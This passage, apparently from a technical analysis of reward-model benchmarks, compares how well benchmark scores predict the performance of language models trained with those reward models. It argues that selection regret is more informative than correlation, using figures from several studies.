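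Malik and colleagues' results depend heavily on the three reward models trained on reversed labels. Leaving them out lowers the correlation for best-of-16 from 0.92 to 0.66 (over the 17 reward models, not the full 113). For PPO, the correlation changes from 0.72 to −0.72, because the remaining reward models with the highest scores are mostly the mismatched ones. Nobody would knowingly choose a reward model trained on reversed labels, so the correlations without those three are closer to what a developer would face when choosing a model.

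Agarwal and colleagues' 11 reward models also differ widely. Three were built for tool calls, and the other eight were general-purpose models that mostly did poorly on them. Some of the 0.84 correlation probably comes from the gap between these two groups, so the benchmark might be less informative to a developer choosing among reward models that were all built for tool calls.

### Whether the top scorer is the best choice

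A developer who uses a benchmark to choose a reward model needs to know how much worse the top scorer is than the best one available. Selection regret measures this difference, but correlation doesn't. Selection regret is ordinary regret where the options are reward models, the learned utility is their benchmark scores, and the true utility is the performance of the language models that use them. Shang and colleagues used the same idea to test harm-aware accuracy. Four of the studies above publish enough results to calculate selection regret.

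| Study and use | Correlation | Selection regret | Average loss from a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16, 17 reward models | 0.92 | 0 | 6.8 points |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 0.72 | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Frick and colleagues, accuracy, DPO | 0.77 | 0 | 26 rating points |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3, PPO | 0.37 | 0 | 3.1 points |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 0.37 (Spearman) | 0 | 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

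Where benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.72 with trained models' performance, choosing the top-scoring reward model was worse than choosing at random, but in two cases with a correlation of 0.37, the top scorer was the best choice. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the top scorer raised Tulu's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while the best reward model raised it to 60.7. A developer who had first excluded the five mismatched reward models would have lost only 0.9 points by choosing the top scorer. In Lai and colleagues' study, the best reward model scored highest on both accuracy and fidelity, although the two measures had very different correlations with performance.

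However, a single choice is also weak evidence, because a random pick from six reward models is the best one a sixth of the time. Averaging selection regret over many smaller sets is more informative, as with the lists of flats. If a developer could use only two of Ma and colleagues' six reward models, drawn at random, choosing the one with the higher benchmark score would give an average regret of 0.057 under PPO, compared with 0.067 for tossing a coin. The reward model with the highest score produced the best policy of the six, but choosing between two by score was little better than chance, partly because the reward model with the lowest score produced the second-best policy.

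Training also adds noise. Ma and colleagues used PPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and training with one reward model gave a score of 0.36 in one subject area and 0.02 in another. When results vary this much, a reward model may rank first by luck. Repeating each training run would show how often that happens.
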